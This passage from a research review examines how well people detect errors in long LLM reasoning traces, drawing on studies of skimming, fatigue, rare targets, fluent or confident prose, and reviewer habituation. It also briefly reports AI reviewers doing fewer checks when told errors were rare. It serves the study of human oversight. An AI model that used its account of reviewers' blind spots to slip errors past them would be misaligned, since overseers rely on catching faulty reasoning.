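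Chen and colleagues report these comments but not how many of the errors the nine people found. How exhausting a trace feels may not predict whether a reader catches the error. The group was also small and unusually practiced. If these users had trouble following the reasoning, people who seldom look at a trace probably would too.

In a larger study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had four groups of 25 each rate a different kind of trace. The problems involved identifying which events in a short list of facts had happened at the same time. One group read raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, another read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, and a third read explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards. The last group read short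 traces that a program built from the relevant facts and that were correct by construction.

Each person read five examples and rated statements about them from 1 to 5. Higher ratings are better in the first two columns below, but lower ratings are better for mental demand.

| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | "No major gaps" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
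| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Program-built correct trace | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are almost certainly averages, because a median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46. Raw traces came last on every measure in the table, and the differences between them and the program-built traces were statistically significant. People found the raw traces tiring, but on average they leaned towards saying they could follow them, since 3.46 is above the midpoint of the scale.

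People rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the raw traces, even though GPT-4o-mini had to summarize each trace in fewer than 100 words and must have left out most of the detail. A short text can feel complete because the reader can't tell what is missing. If a summary leaves out a faulty step, its readers may be more satisfied but less able to find the error, which is a reason not to use readers' impressions to measure how well they find errors.

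The participants in this study didn't look for errors either, and the four kinds of trace differed in style and structure as well as length. The raw traces may have been only hundreds of tokens long, since Bhambri and colleagues limited each example to 1,024 tokens when they trained other models on the same kinds of trace. The results show that people find this style of reasoning hard work at a modest length.

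### Experiments that vary the length

Friedman and colleagues tested how text length affects people's ability to catch errors in a study of 24 people. When the model's output was wrong, people judged it correctly 25% of the time with a short text, 54% with a medium one and 31% with a long one. The short text may have given people too little to check, and the long one too much. With so few participants, the pattern may not hold in a larger group.

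The long texts also had at most 150 words, or about 200 tokens, one-fiftieth of the 10,000-token trace in the arithmetic above. The error was in the conclusion, so people could find it without checking the steps before it. The experiment can't show whether someone would find a wrong step in the middle of a trace that takes half an hour to read.

No published experiment appears to have varied trace length into the thousands of tokens and measured how often people locate the error. The nearest evidence is from He and colleagues, who found that language models were worse at spotting faulty sections in traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than in traces of 1,000 to 3,000. That comparison doesn't isolate length, because models tend to write longer traces on harder problems.

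A proper test with people would put the same error into versions of one trace that differ only in how much correct reasoning surrounds it. The test would also need error-free traces of every length, since the arithmetic implies that false alarms will grow fastest in those, and it would have to vary the distance between the wrong step and the premise it contradicts.

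## Do readers skim, and can they tell which steps to check?

A trace of 10,000 tokens takes about half an hour to read once, so many people will probably skim it. Eye-tracking research on ordinary reading supports this guess. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that research as showing that people cope with large amounts of text by skimming it for the general idea. It is less certain that experts skim, because researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim proofs.

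Knowing the general idea of a trace is often not enough to find a wrong step. Someone who skims the pencil problem will see that the model counts the pencils, counts the pens and adds them together, but may not see that 140 + 24 should be 140 + 28. Readers who skim can still find errors if they slow down at the right steps, which depends on where they look and whether they can tell which steps need checking.

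### Where people look in a chatbot's answer

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 59 people read answers from chatbots such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on their own computers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each of 1,336 conversations, a participant chose a topic from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about it, and either rated one answer at a time or compared two side by side. About ten times a second, software estimated from the webcam which character the participant was looking at and logged the mouse position.

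People gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them. In longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and advanced more slowly. Mouse movements followed eye movements closely in medium and long answers, where people had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. Scrolling records may therefore be a simple way to measure how far people get in a long trace.

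Chang and colleagues grouped the eye movements by pattern and found that readers differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the answer at all. An average gaze position that stays near the beginning could mean that everyone reads slowly or that some people stop early. This matters for finding errors because only the slow readers would reach an error on the last line.

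The study probably understates how much people skim. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and Chang and colleagues removed 24 of the 83 workers after checking how much of the answers they had looked at and how well they had summarized the conversations. The averages also mostly reflect 27 workers, who completed 80% of the tasks.

The answers were much shorter than most reasoning traces, probably a few hundred words each. Chang and colleagues sort the answers into short, medium and long without giving word counts, but small models they trained to imitate them wrote about 229 words or tokens on average (the paper doesn't name the unit).

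The participants were judging which answer they preferred, not looking for errors. They did not know the topics well, and the answers usually had no errors that were obvious to them. People who are checking a text might spread their attention more evenly. If they don't, they will miss more of the errors that come late. That would be a problem for traces like the ones Rezazadeh and Davoodi studied, where serious backtracks in incorrect reasoning clustered towards the end.

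Other eye-tracking studies of model-written text have the same limits. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used laboratory equipment, which is more precise than a webcam, to record 24 people comparing pairs of answers that fitted on a screen. People read the answers they preferred differently from the ones they rejected. In the webcam study, people were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it. Neither result shows whether the way people read an answer caused their preference or resulted from it. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) studied how easily native and second-language speakers of English read longer texts, stories of around 500 words.

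No published study appears to have tracked the eyes of people reading reasoning traces. Even the 500-word stories are only a fifteenth as long as a 10,000-token trace.

### What people do with a raw trace

The closest substitute is a study by Felder and colleagues, who recorded the screens of 18 people as they read three traces by DeepSeek-R1. The participants were recruited through a university mailing list. Each person saw one trace as raw text and the other two in visual layouts that grouped and summarized the steps. The problems were a grade-school calculation, a question about dates in a history passage and a logic puzzle with four houses. The grade-school trace was probably a few hundred words long, judging by a similar one in the paper.

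Several people disliked reading the raw text. One described it as "mainly scrolling endlessly and going up and down constantly", and another described missing valuable insights "because I just give up on reading it". These comments are consistent with complaints of overload in other studies, but they don't show how much of the text people skipped.

The participants also had only a rough idea of what the raw traces contained. Their estimates of how much of a raw trace the model had spent checking and revising its work had a median error of 14.6 percentage points. The error was 0.3 points with the visual layouts, but those displayed the share, so people only had to copy it. With the raw text, 17 of the 18 correctly judged whether the model's final answer was right. This is weak evidence of how well they read the trace, because the problems were easy enough to solve without it.

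Checking and revising took up 65% of the steps in the grade-school trace, 88% in the history trace and 46% in the logic puzzle. One participant noticed that the model had already solved all three problems before this phase began. A reader who stopped at the first answer would have saved a lot of time and still had the correct answer. On a harder problem, though, the model might later correct a wrong first answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, and a reader who had stopped would miss the change.

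Summaries encourage a different kind of skimming. In a pilot study, Felder and colleagues watched four experts use early versions of the layouts. All four started with the overview and opened only selected parts, and one described using the summaries and labels to "narrow my search space". This is efficient if the summary of a faulty part looks suspicious, but a summary like "calculates the number of pencils" gives the expert no reason to open that part and check the multiplication.

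### How much does skimming cost?

The reader from the false-alarm example catches a wrong step 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. Suppose she has time to check only 40 steps of a 200-step trace that contains one error. The table compares two ways of choosing those 40 steps against checking all 200.

| Steps she checks | Chance of finding the error | Expected false alarms | Flags that are right |
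|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 90% | 1.99 | 31% |
| 40 at random | 18% | 0.40 | 31% |
| 40 that include the error half the time | 45% | 0.40 | 53% |

If a reader checks a random fifth of the steps, it takes her a fifth of the time, and she finds a fifth as many errors as she would by checking everything. Her flags are no more reliable than if she had checked every step, because she reads a fifth as many correct steps too. If she is good at choosing which steps to check, she finds half as many errors as she would by checking everything, still in a fifth of the time, and more than half of her flags are right.

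Whether skimming is sensible therefore depends on how well readers choose which steps to check. They could skip a lot, including any approach the model abandons and the many sentences in which Chen and colleagues found no checkable claim. But to skip an abandoned approach safely, a reader has to know that nothing later depends on it.

### Which earlier sentence changes the next one?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace affects a later one. To establish the right answers, they first deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the original depended on the deleted one.

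In symbols, let *q* be the problem, *M* the model, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the sentences of the trace. Sentence *s*ₜ depends on an earlier sentence *s*₍c₎ if

*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*₍c₎)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most likely next token, so a change could not come from random variation. Levy and colleagues left out the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence will simply write it again. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. Scores up to 2 counted as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers discarded the pairs in between.

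One of the problems says that James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week and asks for his weekly total. The seventh sentence of the model's trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
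- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

They also saw a hint, the beginning of what the model wrote instead: "So first, maybe I should find ..." The correct answer is C, though B seems the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions the distance. Deleting C changes how the model organizes its work. Deleting B probably has no effect because the model can still read the distance in the problem.

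Eighty people answered 50 questions of this kind. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Prolific. The questions came from 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 GSM8K problems. The target was always among the first 20 sentences, to keep the reading manageable.

Participants answered an average of 29.0% of the questions correctly, or 14.5 out of 50, when guessing would give 25%, or 12.5. The best participant got 24 right. A background in science or technology made no significant difference, nor did more education, more experience with AI or more time spent on a question. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The second score is below chance, which suggests that participants preferred options that happened to be wrong on those questions, rather than just guessing.

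On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the people chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 10 of them (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, since 11 correct would be 44%.) With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from 23% to 59%, so these answers may have been no better than chance.

### Does this mean people can't find the steps that matter?

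Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take reasoning traces at face value. Their result is good evidence that people cannot tell from the text alone what made a model write a particular sentence. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can find errors, because a sentence can influence what the model writes next without logically supporting it.

In another problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses that cost $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60% of that price. The model correctly calculates a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought that this doubt depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price as $3. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model stated the total instead of questioning it. But that sentence doesn't help a reader check whether $64 is correct, so most participants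 got the question wrong by choosing the sentence that a good checker would examine.

A step's meaning can also change without changing its result. In a problem about a dance class, the model calculates 25% of 16 by dividing 16 by 4. When Levy and colleagues deleted an earlier sentence, the model multiplied by 0.25 instead. The test counts this as dependence, although both methods give 4. Most participants answered that question correctly.

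Repetition can also lead readers to choose the wrong step. One trace says that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, repeats this a few sentences later, and then multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4. The multiplication clearly needs the "four times" fact, and most people chose the first sentence that states it. That choice was wrong, probably because the model still had the repetition to work from.

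So a person could score 25% on this test and still be good at finding false steps. The low scores matter more when a reader has found a false step and wants to know whether it affected the final answer. If the model's later sentences depend on things that people don't notice, she can't reliably tell by reading. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because the test measured effects on a single sentence and not on the answer.

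### Do people agree on the key step?

Lim and colleagues asked a question closer to what a checker needs. In a separate part of their experiment, with traces averaging 3.8 steps, participants named the step that led most directly to the final answer, which the researchers call the key step. They also named a supporting step, one that introduced an important fact, rule or check. Lim and colleagues didn't decide which answers were correct, because logical dependence is hard to define without ambiguity. They measured whether people agreed, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

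α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of people who gave different answers about the same trace. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if all the answers were shuffled among the traces. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more often than the shuffled answers would.

As the table shows, Lim and colleagues found alphas from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step. If two randomly paired answers would differ 75% of the time, an alpha of 0.11 means that 33% of pairs agree, and an alpha of 0.37 means that 53% do, compared with 25% by chance.

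| Format | Alpha, key step | Alpha, supporting step |
|---|---|---|
| Several sampled solutions | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Direct answer | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Plan, then solution | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Series of subproblems | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Reusable template | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Low agreement doesn't prove anyone was wrong, because a trace can have more than one important step. In the pencil problem, readers could reasonably name either step 6, which corrects the number of pencils, or step 7, which adds the pencils and pens.

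Alpha can also be low when people often agree. The step that leads most directly to the answer is frequently the last one. If 80% of all answers were "step 4" and the rest "step 3", two answers picked at random would differ only 32% of the time. If people judging the same trace agreed 76% of the time, alpha would then be just 0.25. The estimates are also uncertain. If this part of the experiment used nine problems, as the error-finding part did, only five or six people judged each trace.

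Still, the results give little evidence that readers share a reliable sense of which steps to check. Two people who each checked only the steps they considered important would often check different ones, even in a text of four steps.

People found the wrong step most often in plain text and in the series of subproblems, even though they agreed least about supporting steps in those two formats. These texts had only about four steps, so people could check every one. Someone with 200 steps and a few minutes has to choose which to check, and no experiment has measured how often the steps people choose include the wrong one.

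## Do people miss more errors when they tire or when errors are rare?

Readers may miss errors because they are tired, or because they have seen so few that they no longer expect any. Psychologists have studied both causes for decades, mostly in people who watch displays or search through images. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in people checking reasoning traces for errors. The experiments on short traces were probably too brief for fatigue to matter much. For example, the students tested by Zhou and colleagues needed only about 11 minutes to read ten solutions.

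### Watching a display

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then reproduced the problem in experiments where Royal Air Force observers watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection during long monitoring the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) say that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

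People may detect fewer targets because their sensitivity falls or because they adopt a stricter criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from everything else. With a stricter criterion, people want more evidence before reporting a target, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell over a session, with an average effect size of 0.71. Critics later objected that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. A false-alarm rate near zero can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but don't think it explains every measured loss.

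### Reading at one's own pace

A wrong step in a reasoning trace stays on the page, unlike Mackworth's signal, which disappeared in a moment. This may matter because the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not fall over time when the signals remain in view.

The best evidence on self-paced work comes from breast cancer screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analyzed the work of 360 experts in England who read mammograms from more than a million women, choosing their own pace and breaks. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change over runs of 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.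 An earlier Norwegian study found a small drop in detections, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

Test sessions outside the clinic have produced mixed results. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalyzed sessions in which 41% to 76% of the images were abnormal. The hit rate fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans, but the CT images scrolled at a fixed speed, so those readers couldn't slow down. The hit rate did not fall reliably in sessions of 50 mammograms, and in sessions of 27 it rose by 15 points. Because the sessions used different kinds of images, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to session length.

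Checking a long trace differs from reading a mammogram in ways that limit this comparison. A radiologist has the whole case at hand and finishes it in about a minute, while someone checking a 10,000-token trace needs half an hour or more and can't see most of the text at any moment. She has to remember earlier steps or scroll back to them, and tiredness could affect how well she does either.

### Does accuracy fall when people judge texts?

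Few studies track accuracy while people judge one text after another, and the two most recent disagree. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people's accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over their first ten answers to 60.9% over answers 21 to 30. Their accuracy at telling whether a text came from an AI stayed at about 56%. The researchers call the trend exploratory because their analysis did not account for differences between participants or for dropouts.

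*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no sign of fatigue. Judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one that seemed human. They chose the text from the control group 45.9% of the time early in a session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% late. But their accuracy was close to chance from the start, so fatigue could not have lowered it much.

Proofreading is closer to checking a trace, but the available research compares types of error, not how well people do early and late in a task. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which they can find only by combining information from several words or sentences. Background noise makes errors of meaning harder to find but not spelling mistakes. If tiredness has a similar effect, a tired reader might still catch an arithmetic error such as 5 × 10 = 55 but miss a tile size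 that contradicts the problem.

Reviewers of AI-written code change their behavior over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But these figures don't show whether the reviewers missed more errors, because the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have learned when to trust them. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behavior, but no decline in the language of their comments.

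### Searching for rare targets

The second cause of misses is low prevalence, meaning that few of the items a person checks contain a target. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later studies, some by Wolfe and his collaborators, found this prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

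People also miss rare kinds of target when targets in general are common. In another test by Wolfe and colleagues, half of the images contained a target, and people missed 11% of the most common kind but 52% of the rarest. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who often sees arithmetic slips in traces might still miss an unusual kind of error.

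Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, propose that when targets are rare, people adopt a stricter criterion for deciding that something is a target, and also give up sooner when they have found nothing. A reader of a reasoning trace who adopted a stricter criterion would let an odd step pass even after noticing it, while a reader who stopped early would not reach the step.

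Researchers still disagree about these explanations. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the cause of misses when people search moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses in attention.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested whether people see the target but answer too quickly. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 images for a tool, such as a hammer, in a session of about 80 minutes. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the results. For the group that could not correct its answers, it also shows the sensitivity and criterion implied by the group's average hit and false-alarm rates.

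| Images with a tool | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) | Missed when corrections were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

With *H* as the hit rate, *F* as the false-alarm rate and *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the formulas are

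*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Sensitivity stayed the same while the criterion became stricter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because of publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

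Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. People answered in under three seconds on average, so such slips should be much rarer when someone reads a trace for several minutes. The prevalence effect could therefore be weaker for traces than for images. But it may not disappear, because even when people could correct themselves, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. Only ten people were in that group, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

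The effects of tiredness and rarity are hard to separate because people learn how rare targets are as a session goes on. In a baggage-search experiment cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2014), people missed targets more often as the session went on when 2% of the bags contained one, but not when targets were common. Some of what looks like fatigue may therefore be a change in what people expect.

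### How many errors get through in 1,000 traces?

Suppose a reader checks 1,000 traces and misses errors at the same rates as people missed tools in images when they couldn't correct their answers. Because those rates come from image searches, the example shows only how the number of missed errors could depend on how common errors are.

| Faulty traces | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Sound traces flagged |
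|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 10% | 450 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 20 (2%) | 31% | 13.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

Fewer errors get past the reader when errors are rare, because there are fewer to miss. About 9% of the traces she accepts are faulty when half the set is faulty, compared with 0.6% when errors are rare. But she misses a larger share of the errors when they are rare. If her miss rate were the same as on the half-faulty set, only two of the 20 errors would pass, but on average about six would. With the miss rates from the group that could correct its answers, the expected number would be 0.8 and the actual number 2.

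Wrong steps can also be rare within a long trace. If every trace has 200 steps, including one wrong step, all the traces are faulty but only 0.5% of the steps are wrong. In a faulty solution of four to seven steps, a single wrong step makes up 14% to 25% of the steps. If readers respond to how often they meet a wrong step, a long trace could make them less willing to call a step wrong, even when they know the trace contains an error.

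The reader in the earlier false-alarm example caught 90% of wrong steps and marked 1% of correct ones. If her criterion became stricter by the same amount as the tool searchers' did between 50% and 2% prevalence, she would catch only 69% of wrong steps, and her false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.09%. In a 200-step trace with one error, 79% of her flags would be right, up from 31%. The earlier arithmetic kept both rates fixed, so it may overstate false alarms and understate misses in long traces.

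### Do experiments overstate how well people check?

Participants in experiments on reasoning traces see many errors. Nine out of ten solutions in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues were wrong, as were about half of the plain-text traces that Lim and colleagues tested. In ordinary use, the share of traces with errors depends on how hard the problem is. Even among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues' experts found wrong steps far more often on hard problems than on easy ones. If people reading traces miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), the experiments will overstate how well readers detect errors in ordinary use, most of all on easy problems, where a model is usually right.

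People may also check less when they think a model is rarely wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers do this when checking short financial briefs drafted by another AI. When the researchers told the reviewers that the error rate was 3%, although it was 30%, they made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, and nine lookups were enough to check every line. The experiment tested only one AI model, so it isn't evidence about how people review.

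The same experiment shows why checking less can be sensible. According to the instructions, a lookup takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that, as AI systems become more reliable, employers may find it harder and more expensive to motivate employees to check them.

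The prevalence effect may also be weaker in ordinary use. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but people who read traces often never find out. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even broadened their idea of what counted as a target when targets became rare. A reader who did this with traces might start to flag harmless steps, such as a "wait" followed by a correct check, and so raise more false alarms instead of missing more errors.

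Readers might miss fewer errors if errors were less rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets once they were rare again. Companies that employ people to label data already mix in items with known answers, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026). Organizers of trace checking could likewise add traces with planted errors, but each long trace would take a lot of the reader's time.

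## Does fluent or confident prose hide errors?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in a text. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to read, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear typeface. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fluent explanations made readers feel that they understood more without improving their comprehension.

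Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right. In the pencil problem, "140 + 24 = 164 pencils" reads as easily as the correct sum would. Fluency is different from confidence, since a text can be easy to read and full of doubts. Recent experiments on model-written reasoning have mostly varied its tone or whether participants saw it, so they test fluency only indirectly.

### Less checking, or a higher bar for doubt?

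Fluent prose could make readers miss errors in two ways. They may check less because nothing in the text slows them down. Or they may check as carefully as before but need stronger evidence before calling a step wrong, as people also do when the things they are looking for are rare. Readers would have to check more in the first case, but in the second they would only have to report the doubts they already have.

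To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to count false alarms (sound traces that readers flag) as well as missed errors. Suppose a reader flags 70% of flawed traces and 15% of sound ones when the prose is awkward, but only 49% of flawed traces when it is fluent.

| Prose and reader | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward prose | 70% | 15% | 1.6 |
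| Fluent prose, and she accepts 30% of traces unchecked | 49% | 10.5% | 1.2 |
| Fluent prose, and she wants more evidence | 49% | 5.6% | 1.6 |

If the reader skips some checks, her hits and false alarms both fall by 30%. If she instead adopts a stricter criterion for reporting errors, she distinguishes flawed traces from sound ones as well as before, but her false alarms fall by almost two thirds. An experiment therefore needs sound traces as well as flawed ones, and enough readers to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 10.5% from one of 5.6%. Reading times would also help, because skipping checks should shorten them.

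### Confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tone with 800 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. They did not have to locate the error, so the results cover only detection. The median session lasted 6.8 minutes, which suggests that the reasoning was no more than a paragraph or two.

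GPT-4V wrote sound reasoning for 400 situations, and the researchers planted one error in most of these samples. For an omission, they removed a sentence the verdict depended on. For a contradiction, they reversed the main claim of a sentence to contradict an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied the tone with a few words, such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions, "likely" and "suggests" in neutral ones, and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones.

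People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the hallucinations and only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound traces. The low rate for omissions fits the expectation that missing steps are hard to find, but Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may have noticed the gap and thought the missing premise too obvious to mention. Omissions matter in practice because they were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models.

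People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The difference was statistically significant and largest for omissions, but agreement and trust barely changed with tone.

These percentages seem to include the sound traces, though. The average for the three tones is 46%, which is close to the 48% of all traces that people flagged on average but well below the figure for flawed traces, about 58%. The ten-point drop therefore combines more missed errors with fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms probably can't explain the whole drop, because only about a quarter of the traces were sound and people flagged few of those. Confident wording does seem to have hidden some errors, but the pooled percentages don't show whether people checked less or wanted more evidence before flagging a trace.

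### Do people check less when they agree with the answer?

Park and colleagues report that people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to flag an error, with a correlation of −0.29. But people answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have led them to disagree. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention.

The verdicts allow a better test because the researchers chose them. They made two versions of each situation, one with the verdict from the benchmark that supplied the pictures and one with the opposite verdict. When the reasoning was sound, people's agreement averaged 5.86 out of 7 with the benchmark's verdict and 2.54 with the opposite verdict. The table shows the share of traces that people flagged, averaged over the three types of error, and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from those shares.

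| Model's verdict | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 46% | 4% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Opposite of the benchmark | 69% | 27% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

When people mostly agreed with the verdict, they missed more errors, but their false-alarm rate also fell from 27% to 4%. If they had simply skipped more checks, it would have fallen only to about 18%. It looks much more like they applied a stricter criterion for calling reasoning flawed. The 4% represents only about four people, so the higher sensitivity in the first row may be due to chance. Still, nothing suggests that agreement made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

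Disagreement, rather than agreement, may have changed people's behavior. Someone who rejects a moral verdict has some reason to suspect the reasoning behind it, even if she can't find the error, and she may use the question about errors to object to the verdict. Some of the 27% would then reflect such objections. People checking arithmetic are less likely to do this, because they can calculate the answer themselves.

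### How models did on the same errors

Park and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same general question. The models detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the hallucinations and 30% to 68% of the omissions, so omissions were hardest for them too.

The wording of the question made a large difference. The table compares people with a model that judged the traces under three different instructions.

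| Judge and instructions | Omissions | Contradictions | Hallucinations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, general question | 39% | 69% | 66% | 15.5% |
| Model, general question | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Model, with definitions of the three errors | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Model, asked to look for missing premises | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

When asked the general question, the model missed slightly more omissions than people did. Giving it definitions of the three errors raised its score on omissions from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms. Asking it directly to look for missing premises raised the score further, but the model then flagged half of the sound traces. The model's scores may be too high because GPT-5.2, which Park and colleagues used as a judge throughout the paper, had also screened these traces.

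People never received the definitions, so some of the gap between 39% and 79% may come from the instructions rather than a difference in ability. A reader who knows to look for missing premises might find many more of them.

### Does seeing the reasoning make wrong answers more convincing?

A trace could also mislead people just by being there, because visible working makes an answer look careful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow the subject but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

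Five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers. One group saw the raw traces, and the paper's example of a trace is several hundred words long. The other four groups saw a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, or only the answer.

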